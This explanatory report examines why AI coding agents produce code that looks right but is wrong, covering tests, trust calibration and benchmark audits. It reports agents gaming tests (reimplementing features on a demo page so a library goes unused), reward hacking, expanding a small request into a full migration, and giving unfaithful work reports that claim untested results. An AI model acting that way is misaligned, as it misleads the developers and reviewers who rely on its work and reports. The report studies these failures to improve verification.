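# Plausible but Wrong: The Reliability of AI Coding Agents, Developers' Trust and the Checks They Add

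## What coding agents do, and how code can look right and be wrong

A coding agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps, reading and editing a code base (the files that make up a piece of software) and running commands. A language model chooses each step, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model. By 2026 developers were handing such agents whole tasks, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or writing the tests for either. Much of this work is good. Some of it is plausible but wrong, meaning that it reads well and passes the available tests but does not do what was needed.

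*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in December 2025, describes a similar case involving Vendetect, a plagiarism detector for software. Vendetect compares repositories (stored projects with their full history), finds code that one has copied from another, and identifies the commit, or saved change, that the copy came from (Trail of Bits, *Detecting code copying at scale with Vendetect*, 2025).

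A developer suspected that a new open-source tool contained their code without a licence, and ran Vendetect to check. Vendetect crashed and printed a stack trace, which lists the functions a program was running when it failed. The developer turned to Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Trail of Bits does not name the version). Claude examined the code and the trace and blamed a complicated recursive function (one that calls itself) in the part of Vendetect that analyses a project's history. The suspicion was reasonable, because a Python function that calls itself too many times can exhaust its memory and crash. Claude rewrote the function as a loop, opened a detailed issue describing the bug, and submitted the rewrite as a long pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before merging it into the project.

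The reviewer was the engineer who had written Vendetect, including this function, but months had passed and the explanation seemed plausible. When the engineer ran the proposed version, it no longer crashed, but the output was now empty. The project's unit tests, which check individual pieces of the program, also failed.

So the engineer went back to the original code, reproduced the crash and, after some minutes of debugging, found the cause outside Vendetect. The developer's repository contained two files with the same name, except that one began with a capital letter. Both people were using macOS, which by default treats two such names as identical. Git, the program that stores a project's history, therefore stopped with an error, and Vendetect printed that error followed by the stack trace. The recursive function hadn't caused the crash, since its inputs never let it call itself more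 than a few times. The engineer kept the function and changed Vendetect to print a clearer message.

This is one anecdote, from an engineer arguing for better verification tools, and the existing tests caught the error once somebody ran them. But a reviewer who checked only that the crash was gone would have merged a plagiarism detector that could not detect plagiarism.

### One task from request to merge

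A test is a short program that runs part of the software on an input with a known answer and compares the output with that answer. For a shop's discount function, a test might supply a price of 100 and a discount of 10 percent, and pass if the function returns 90. Testing would miss an error in how the function handles a discount of 110 percent unless somebody wrote a test for that as well. A function that returned 90 for every input would also pass the first test. Passing a test in this way, without doing the task, is called reward hacking. Researchers who doubt a set of tests sometimes write strengthened tests, which are extra tests meant to catch wrong changes that the original ones missed.

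Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, includes the example request "fix the failing tests". The person who types it may not notice what it leaves out. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that developers rarely give a complete specification at the start and tend to refine the request once they see what the agent produces.

The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, then searches for the relevant files and reads those. A developer watching sees the file names and search terms, but will find it much harder to notice a relevant file that the agent never opened. The agent's working memory, its context window, is also limited. When it fills up, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, and detailed instructions from early in the session can be lost.

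The agent then edits the code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it changes a file or runs a command. Recent versions start in a different mode, where a classifier automatically reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. The user can still interrupt at any time but doesn't have to approve each edit, and the classifier doesn't check whether the code is correct.

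The agent then runs the tests again, and if some still fail it goes back to reading and editing. The developer can inspect the commands and their results, and Claude Code also saves them in a file on the user's machine, so there is usually a record of what happened. The model decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a turn ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

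The agent then writes a work report, an account of what it changed, ran and established. This is the first thing many developers read carefully. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers rarely follow each action, so the report is often the main account of the work. Another agent that picks up the task in a new session may also rely on it.

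If the project uses pull requests, the change now goes to a page others can see. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, that page has separate tabs for the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, the changed lines, and any findings from code scanners, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*. The automated checks run on the submitted version. GitHub's *Deploying code* lists examples, including builds (attempts to assemble the software into a working program), tests and code scanning. A human mostly sees whether each check passed. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes how some projects disable the merge button until the required checks pass and at least one other person approves the change.

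That approval comes from code review. A reviewer reads the diff, which shows the lines that the change removes and adds, and decides whether the change does its job and belongs in the project. The diff omits most of the surrounding code and does not show the session in which the agent worked. In the Vendetect case, reading the diff would not have revealed two colliding file names in someone else's repository.

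Longer code is harder to review. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that agents' fixes were consistently longer than the human reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests to grade the repairs. They also argue that when an AI writes both the code and its tests, the tests no longer count as independent evidence. The reviewer then has to read the code and also check whether the tests capture what the developer wanted.

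### Four different faults

An agent's work can be wrong in several ways, and a check that finds one may miss another. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to review agents' pull requests. Maintainers could reject a change because it failed to resolve the issue or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor. Those reasons correspond to wrong behaviour, damage to other code and poor maintainability. The fourth fault is a false account of the work, which lies outside the code.

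Wrong behaviour includes code that runs without errors but does something other than what the developer asked for. In one session that Tang and colleagues analysed, a developer asked for pagination, wanting explicit page navigation, and the agent built a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. The mismatch can also be subtler. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that adds 1 to a number into Python, and all three produced the same obvious translation. But a C integer has a maximum size, and C doesn't define what happens when a program exceeds it, whereas Python's integers keep growing. This matters only if the original program reached the limit and relied on what happened there, which nobody can tell from the function alone.

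Damage to other code means that a change breaks something that used to work, sometimes while solving the problem at hand. Claude's rewrite of Vendetect broke working code without really fixing the original problem. The risk grows when an agent does more than the developer asked. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who wanted only to let one database column hold empty values, and an agent that expanded this into a full migration workflow. An existing test suite is good at catching such damage if it covers the part that broke and somebody runs all of it.

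Code with poor maintainability works correctly now but is harder for the next developer to change. It may be needlessly long, ignore the project's conventions, or recheck for errors that an earlier step has ruled out. Tests usually don't catch these problems, so someone has to read the code to notice them, and experienced maintainers can disagree about how much they matter.

A false account is an unfaithful report of the agent's work. A report is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim that the session's records contradict or do not support. Yang and colleagues give the example of a developer whose server gave errors about missing database tables. The agent added instructions to create the tables, but falsely reported that this ensured they would exist in time. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after being challenged, and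 found that the routine discarded every instruction meant for the database because each block of instructions began with a comment.

Unfaithful reports also appear in benchmarks. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Such a report may still be true, since an untested program can work, and "unfaithful" does not imply an intention to deceive. An agent can also describe an unfinished job accurately or misdescribe one that succeeded, so testing the finished software does not show whether the report was faithful. That requires comparing the report with the session's records.

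### Trust, reliance and calibration

When an agent delivers a finished change and a confident report, the developer must decide how much to check. Discussions of that decision often use "trust" for several different things. Here, trust is what a developer believes about an agent, reliance is how far the developer acts on its output unchecked, and trustworthiness is how reliable the agent actually is. These distinctions follow older work on machines such as autopilots. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, which the attitude guides but does not fully determine. For example, a developer facing a deadline may merge unchecked code from an agent they do not trust, while a developer working on payments may read every line from an agent they do trust.

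Calibration is the match between a developer's trust and the agent's actual reliability on that kind of task. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators distrusted automated controllers, rejected them and lost the benefit. In code review, two rates measure the corresponding errors. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong changes that a reviewer approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct changes that a reviewer refuses. A reviewer can bring the first rate to zero by refusing every change, or the second by approving every change, so both rates are needed to judge a reviewer's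 accuracy.

Lee and See add two ideas that matter for agents whose abilities change every few months. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. When resolution is low, a large improvement in the machine barely changes what its user believes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than the whole system. For example, a developer might reasonably trust an agent to rename a variable throughout a project but distrust it on the code that handles passwords.

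*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises software research for equating trust with how often developers accept generated code. Time pressure and the stakes of the task also affect acceptance, and many developers who doubt the accuracy of AI assistants use them anyway. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes a similar problem with calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are different ideas but are measured in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's advice. An acceptance rate is therefore primarily evidence of reliance, and inferring trust from it requires further assumptions.

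Baltes and colleagues also borrow a distinction from philosophy between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which matches the facts. Someone who reads glowing reports of a person's performance may be justified in trusting that person and still be mistaken, because the reports were forged. A careful developer can be in much the same position when an agent's report misdescribes its work, though no one has forged anything.

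How much evidence a developer needs also depends on what happens to the change next, so one level of checking cannot suit every use of an agent. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, imagine the same patch in two settings. If a developer reads it before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits it without review, the main concern is how severe a failure could be, because nobody will notice a subtle error until the software fails in use. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it.

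### What agents could do by late 2026

Despite these faults, agents can do substantial programming work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures an agent's ability by how long a human expert would need for tasks that METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, that time was around 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure times above 16 hours. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a model that can install and test software on its own and troubleshoot problems it sees on the screen. Also in 2026, an engineer supervising Claude ported Bun, a large programming tool, to the Rust language in 11 days.

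METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score them. METR itself calls them much cleaner than real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, which were not limited to coding. None of the models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led Epoch's index of general capability.

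*FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) grades code changes on whether they are fit to merge, and gives zero to any solution that fails an essential requirement. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These are weighted scores on deliberately large and demanding tasks, so they do not mean that more than half of everyday changes are wrong. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, writes that models still struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints and anticipate a change's long-term consequences. A project's tests seldom cover any of these.

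## Why agents produce errors that are hard to see

At least five mechanisms can make wrong code look right. Experiments have demonstrated four of them, though some only partly. The fifth, that polished code now misleads its readers, is mostly conjecture.

### Tests check only some inputs

A test suite samples a program's behaviour and gives no information about inputs that nobody thought to try. Suppose a developer wants a function that returns the median, or middle value, of a list with an odd number of entries. The correct version sorts the list and takes the entry in the middle:

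```python
def median(values):
    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
```

The developer writes two tests:

```python
assert median([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert median([10, 20, 30, 40, 50]) == 30
```

This version forgets to sort, and passes both:

```python
def median(values):
    return values[len(values) // 2]
```

Both test lists happen to be in order already. Given the list 9, 1, 5, the wrong version returns 1, but the correct answer is 5.

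This matters for training as well as for checking. One common way to train a coding model is to have it write many programs, test each one, and adjust the model to make programs like the passing ones more likely. Both versions of the median function would earn the same reward.

Training can reward wrong programs when there are too few tests to catch them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small model on the same 250 short Python tasks. Some copies were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and others for passing a separate set of about a hundred. The smaller test sets rewarded 2,821 programs that would have failed the larger ones, and an audit confirmed that 48% of these programs were wrong.

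So training does reward wrong code, but it's less clear that this makes a model write more of it. On new tasks, the copies trained with few tests ended only 0.2 percentage points behind the others. Wrong code that passed the tests did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same errors. Zhang's models were far smaller than those behind commercial agents, and the training was short, so the effect on a large model is still unknown.

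*PreciseCoder* (2026) found a clearer side effect in a model trained to repair programs. The reward depended only on unit tests, and the model learned to pass them by editing more. On 200 programs with no bugs, the share it left unchanged fell from 30.8% to 20.5%. Every training task started from a broken program, so the model was never rewarded for leaving correct code alone.

Agents can also write code to satisfy a set of tests. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table as a reusable library for another web framework. The researchers ran 222 tests of the table's behaviour on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In twelve of the eighteen runs, the agent could also run these tests and see their names and results, but not their code.

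Eleven of those twelve runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the eleven, the demonstration page contained its own copy of at least one main feature, such as sorting, and the library's version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns in one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library, and the agent reported the work as implemented.

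The instructions explicitly called for reusable parts and ruled out a monolithic demo. Because the tests were sound, Ma and colleagues don't call the result reward hacking, although it fits the broader sense of the term. Eighteen runs of one task show that this happens but are little help in estimating how often.

### One misreading in both the code and its tests

The median example assumes that whoever wrote the tests knew the right answers. An agent that misunderstands a request can write the wrong function and then write tests that expect the wrong results.

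In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, an account from the software company Salesforce, Pandey describes a hypothetical case in which an agent misinterprets an ambiguous requirement near the start and all its later work is consistent with that reading. The build succeeds, the tests pass and a reviewer approves the diff. The team discovers the misreading only after the merge.

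That case is hypothetical, but Pandey also describes a real feature where something similar could have happened. Salesforce's agents were adding a control that let users disconnect part of a mobile app from its data source. They found most of what they needed in the existing code, but not whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep any fixed part of it. The workflow asked the team, which chose to clear everything. This contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow corrected the success criteria and the tests before implementation continued. If the team hadn't been asked, the agents might well have built the old assumption into both the code and the tests.

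*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examines whether models write less effective tests after seeing faulty code. The study used faulty programs that models had written for short exercises. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model was asked for them after the faulty code in the same conversation, and 25% when it saw only the task description in a new conversation.

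A language model bases each new piece of text on the text already in its context, so faulty code can shape the tests that follow. Neither the number of tests nor the share of the program's lines they ran explained the gap, and the researchers suspect the tests' expected answers. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests didn't close the gap. The experiment used small or older models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and left out the easiest faults, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent on a large project.

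Even the fresh conversation missed three faults in four, so a shared misreading explains only part of the problem. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write test suites for whole applications from a specification. The best agent's suites caught 55% of planted faults, although programs that the same agents wrote from the same specifications passed up to 93% of the reference tests. Many suites were too small. Better inputs aren't enough either. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), generated tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the researchers supplied inputs that triggered the fault and an explicit description of the correct behaviour.

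Stronger agents show a similar weakness. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built software features in successive stages. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, hidden tests of the new behaviour passed 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% across all stages. The agent's passing tests were therefore almost no indication of whether the hidden tests would pass. In 239 stages, the hidden tests failed even though the agent's tests exercised every stated criterion and the stage did not directly follow a failed one. Wrong logic or a misread specification explained 54% of these failures, but *FeatureArc* doesn't separate the two causes.

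### Vague requests

Sometimes a request allows more than one reading, and the agent chooses a reasonable one that the developer didn't intend. One agent, for example, built endless scrolling, an ordinary kind of pagination, for a developer who wanted numbered pages. Such code can be entirely correct for the reading the agent chose, so a reviewer who doesn't realise the request was ambiguous may see nothing wrong with it.

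Pandey separates two kinds of missing information. The first, a lookup, has an answer somewhere in the project, such as which naming convention a package follows, so an agent that guesses has missed available evidence. The second, a judgment, needs a person to decide, for example, what should happen when a user disconnects a data source. If the agent guesses in that case, it makes a product decision without saying so.

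*FeatureArc* suggests that some specifications seem vague only because the agent failed to check the information it had. The researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests passed but the hidden tests failed. In 34, the specification explicitly stated the first unmet expectation. In 12, the expectation could be inferred from the specifications, and in the other 14, from the code the agent started with.

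Everyday requests are less complete than those in a benchmark. Wang and colleagues also report on 8,728 sessions at Tencent, the Chinese technology company where most of them work. Users sent a follow-up in 43.5% of the sessions. Of the first follow-ups, 30.1% added a constraint and 19.7% clarified a requirement, according to an AI model's labels. Some of these users had probably changed their minds or chosen to work in steps, so the figures don't show how often an agent guessed wrong.

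Individual sessions therefore demonstrate this mechanism, but explanations for why agents guess when they could ask are still conjecture. Wang and colleagues, in the *Position* paper that questioned AI-written tests, describe a "clarification spiral". The model starts work without inferring unstated constraints, the user rejects the result and explains more, and new misunderstandings appear. They note that benchmark pass rates do not measure how well the agent communicated. If training uses similar scores, it may not reward agents for asking good questions.

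### Errors that accumulate

A long task offers many chances to go wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the usual illustration. If a task has N necessary steps, and each is correct with probability p, then

$$P(\text{all steps correct}) = p^N$$

With 100 steps at 99% each, this is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Now suppose the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any harm. A step then leaves a lasting error with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and

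$$P(\text{no lasting error}) = \left[1 - (1-p)(1-c)\right]^N$$

If the agent catches nine errors in ten, this becomes 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%.

Both results assume that the steps are independent, meaning that earlier steps don't change the chance of making an error or of catching one. In real tasks, an earlier mistake can make later ones more or less likely. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of 20 linked tasks involving web services. The models succeeded 33 percentage points more often than the product of their success rates on the separate tasks would predict. Part of that gap may come from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, so a model could sometimes pass without completing all 20 tasks.

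For coding, the closest test is *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), which gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of real Python projects. Each request built on the code as the agent had left it, and nobody told the agent whether that code was correct. The agents completed 95% of requests when each was given separately, starting from correct code. They finished 51% of the chains with every test passing, and 39% without failing a request or breaking an earlier test at any point.

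If each of 20 requests had an independent 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed 36% of the time, close to the 39% observed. This match doesn't show that the requests were independent, because a flawless run depends only on how often an agent fails while everything so far is correct. In fact, requests built on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as those built on sound code. Some of the requests built on mistakes were harder anyway, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the original developers' code.

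Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, argue that researchers should compare results on a whole task with a prediction from its separate stages in this way before they blame an agent's failure on length. They add that a mismatch doesn't reveal its cause. An earlier failure had a larger effect in *FeatureArc* than in BOBA. Agents passed the next stage's new tests 70.2% of the time after a success and 22.6% after a failure. The gap was similar when comparing agents on the same stage of the same task, with rates of 72.6% and 29.0%.

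Catching nine errors in ten is optimistic. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered unaided from 56.8% of later ones. At that rate, the formula above gives a 65% chance of finishing 100 steps without a lasting error. Mistakes seem much harder to catch once the stage in which the agent made them is over. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the *FeatureArc* agents did not notice the earlier failure. Noticing was the main difficulty, since the agents repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where they did notice it.

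*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models how recovery from hidden errors affects long runs. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up a hidden error, and a run that carries one has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never recovers from hidden errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. A 25% chance of recovery at each step raises that to about 60%. The model's numbers are illustrative, but recovery also helped in BOBA. After each failed request, telling the agent once that verification had failed and giving it one chance to repair its work raised chain completion from 51% to 59%.

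Accumulation also hides where an error began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on general research questions. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so these percentages may be imprecise.

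AI systems can complete very long tasks correctly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that did so by splitting its task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors as it went. With 99% accuracy per step and no correction, the chance of finishing a million steps would be effectively zero. Software requests rarely divide into such small steps, and an agent can't correct an error unless something reveals it.

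### Polish that costs nothing

Writing code with clear names, helpful comments and a tidy structure used to take time, and a person who spent that time had probably thought about the logic too. Reviewers could therefore reasonably treat neat code as a sign of care. A language model writes neat code in almost no extra time, whether the logic is right or wrong. If reviewers still treat neatness as a sign of care, they will approve more wrong code than they used to.

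The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Some of it comes from the Claude runs in *Building to the Test*. The three runs without access to the behaviour tests produced libraries that looked well kept, with a packaging file, strict type checking and ten or eleven test files each. Each library failed between 33 and 57 of the 222 behaviour tests. The six runs with access passed all 222, but none included a packaging file or any tests of its own. In these nine runs of one task, the tidier libraries were less correct. No human reviewers judged the results, though, so the experiment can't show that the tidier libraries would have fooled anyone.

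In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied whether better models make less noticeable mistakes. They had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then check one another's answers. The checkers were less likely to reject a wrong answer when it came from a stronger model. This fits the idea that capable models make convincing errors. However, the checkers were AI models, most of them small by current standards, and none of the questions involved code.

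### How a better release can hide a larger share of its errors

If visible mistakes disappear faster than hidden ones, an agent can improve a great deal while its remaining errors become harder to find. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and assume that every correct change looks right.

| Invented figures for 100 changes | Old release | New release |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong | 30 | 12 |
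| Visibly wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong but looks right | 10 | 8 |
| Correct | 70 | 88 |
| Looks right in total | 80 | 96 |
| Error rate among changes that look right | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Errors fall by 60% and visible warnings by 80%. A developer who judges the releases by their obvious failures will see the 80% drop, but the changes this developer is tempted to merge are only a third less likely to be wrong.

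The new release is still better, and with the same amount of checking it does less damage. But it can leave more bugs in the project if the developer checks its work less. Suppose careful review caught half of the old release's ten hidden errors, so that five reached the project. If the developer is impressed by the new release and stops reviewing, all eight of its hidden errors get through.

The results in *Variation in Verification* suggest that real releases follow this pattern, at least outside programming. The results in *FeatureArc* are more mixed. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in that benchmark, passed the hidden tests of new behaviour in 68.6% of stages that ended with its own tests passing and 68.1% of those that ended with a failure. Its own test results were therefore almost useless as a warning of hidden failures. But the same was true of Kimi K3, one of the weaker agents,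 so greater ability can't be the whole explanation.

### Does human code have the same faults?

People also write tidy code that passes its tests but is wrong, so much of this section applies to them too. A small test suite can miss a bug no matter who wrote the program. Agents' tests aren't necessarily worse than people's. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) used planted faults to compare tests written by three coding agents with tests written by humans. On average, the agents' tests caught 8 percentage points more of the faults, although tests from one agent, Codex, caught slightly fewer than the human tests.

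*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents were more likely to add mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database. Mocks make a test easier to write, but a test full of them can miss failures in how the real components work together. The study raises this as a possible consequence but doesn't measure any resulting bugs.

Agent-written code does not seem to be a poor foundation in itself either; the trouble came from mistakes that nobody had found. When Cuadron and Gupta first made sure that the existing code was correct, agents completed the next request, on average, only about one percentage point less often on agent-written code than on human-written code.

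Training on test results is more specific to agents. Developers also work towards whatever their employers measure, but they didn't form their habits by being rewarded for passing tests on many thousands of programs. It is unclear how much this training contributes to the errors of current agents, because Zhang found little harm in small models.

Agents misread requests and guess at unclear ones much as people do. A developer who writes both the code and the tests can repeat a misunderstanding in both, and a contractor may guess at what a vague request means. The main difference is that a person who works on a feature for a week has many chances to mention an assumption to a colleague, while an agent can go from request to finished pull request without any such conversation, unless its workflow requires one, as Salesforce's did.

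The evidence on how errors accumulate lacks a proper human comparison. The original developers' code passes the hidden tests in BOBA and *FeatureArc*, but only because the researchers chose tests that it passed. Neither benchmark included a test in which people worked through the same chain of requests, without feedback, to measure how many of their own earlier mistakes they would notice.

Of the reasons agents' errors are hard to see, the ease of producing neat code is the most likely to be new. Careless programmers could always write neat code, but it took effort, and many didn't bother. With agents, anyone can produce it without that effort. Evidence is missing on whether experienced reviewers still treat neatness as a sign of care when they know that an agent wrote the code.

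## Audits of code that had passed its tests

To find out how often wrong code passes its tests, researchers re-examine changes that passed. Most of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks come from real projects and many teams have published their agents' solutions. One audit faulted about a fifth of the passing changes, and another about half. They applied different standards, both of which are open to dispute.

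### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks is based on a resolved issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the developers' fix or the tests.

Once the agent has finished, a program runs two sets of tests on its code. The first set comes from the pull request that originally resolved the issue. Those tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix, so they check for the new behaviour. The tests in the second set pass both before and after the developers' fix, so a failure there means the agent has broken something. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes, and nobody reads its code.

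According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from one was enough to remove it. They looked mainly for vague issue descriptions and for tests that would reject a correct fix. The standard criteria did not cover tests that would accept a wrong fix, although a developer could raise that problem in a comment.

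### What maintainers would merge

In its March 2026 study, METR asked whether changes that passed the benchmark's tests were good enough to merge. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them where each change came from.

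The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only about 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47. Most of the rejections seem to have been close calls, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. A rejection in this study is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to correct for this.

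An agent close to the study's average would pass the tests on 56 of 100 tasks and have 21 of those changes accepted. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 21% divided by 0.68, or about 31%. The automated score stays at 56% because every human fix passes the tests, so the gap is 25 percentage points. The maintainers refused 35 of the 56 passing changes, and the adjustment attributes ten of those refusals to the noise that also affected human fixes. The other 25 refusals make up 45% of the passing changes.

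The adjusted gap averaged 24.2 points across the five models, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes.

METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With a sample of 47, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would put the refused share in the example above anywhere from 32% to 53%. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so that figure may partly reflect how strict that person was.

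The table also shows METR's estimates of the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

| Model and release | Passing changes reviewed | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
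| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

Maintainers' reasons for refusing code changed from model to model. They accepted far more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also found more that passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate rose little. On many tasks where its predecessor had failed the tests, its code passed them, but maintainers still objected to the code's quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Some of the refused code therefore worked, so METR's "roughly half" is not an estimate of how much passing code is wrong.

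The data in the table are too limited to show whether the gap between test scores and real usefulness is growing, and METR itself calls this evidence weak. The adjusted automated score rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5 and the trend line is based on only five models. When METR left out GPT-5, the one model that hadn't led the field at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

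A more basic objection is that each agent had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, and the 47 human fixes were final versions. METR accepts this and doesn't present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. It thinks better instructions could remove many of the complaints. But the result still applies to a developer who merges an agent's first attempt because the tests pass.

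METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, since their own projects had merged them, and this could have favoured the humans. The tasks were also small. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, so the study has little bearing on the large changes that agents now submit.

### What stronger tests catch

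In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked only for wrong behaviour. They note that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular fix, so the tests don't have to distinguish that fix from every wrong one. Yu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 write stronger tests for all 500 tasks.

The model first reads the issue, the developers' fix and the existing tests, then writes more tests. It then loosens any test that depends on an incidental detail of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Another program traces which nearby lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model writes further tests for any of those lines that the tests haven't run.

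A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so in the second stage the model rewrites the developers' fix into mutants, versions meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. One task concerned a format for astronomical data in which the word NO marks a missing value, and the correct fix accepts any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant that accepted "NO" and "no" but rejected "No" passed every existing test.

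A majority vote of three AI judgments decides whether a mutant behaves differently from the developers' fix. If the mutant behaves differently but passes the tests, the model writes a new test to catch it. If the mutant behaves identically but fails the tests, the model relaxes them. On a sample of 100 mutants, the votes agreed with human judgments 98% of the time.

Yu and colleagues ran the finished tests on 11,041 changes that had passed the original ones, all from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent, TRAE running the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. In half of the 500 tasks, the new tests rejected at least one change that had passed the original ones. UTBoost, an earlier effort to strengthen the same benchmark, had rejected only 105 of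 these changes, so the measured share of wrong code depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

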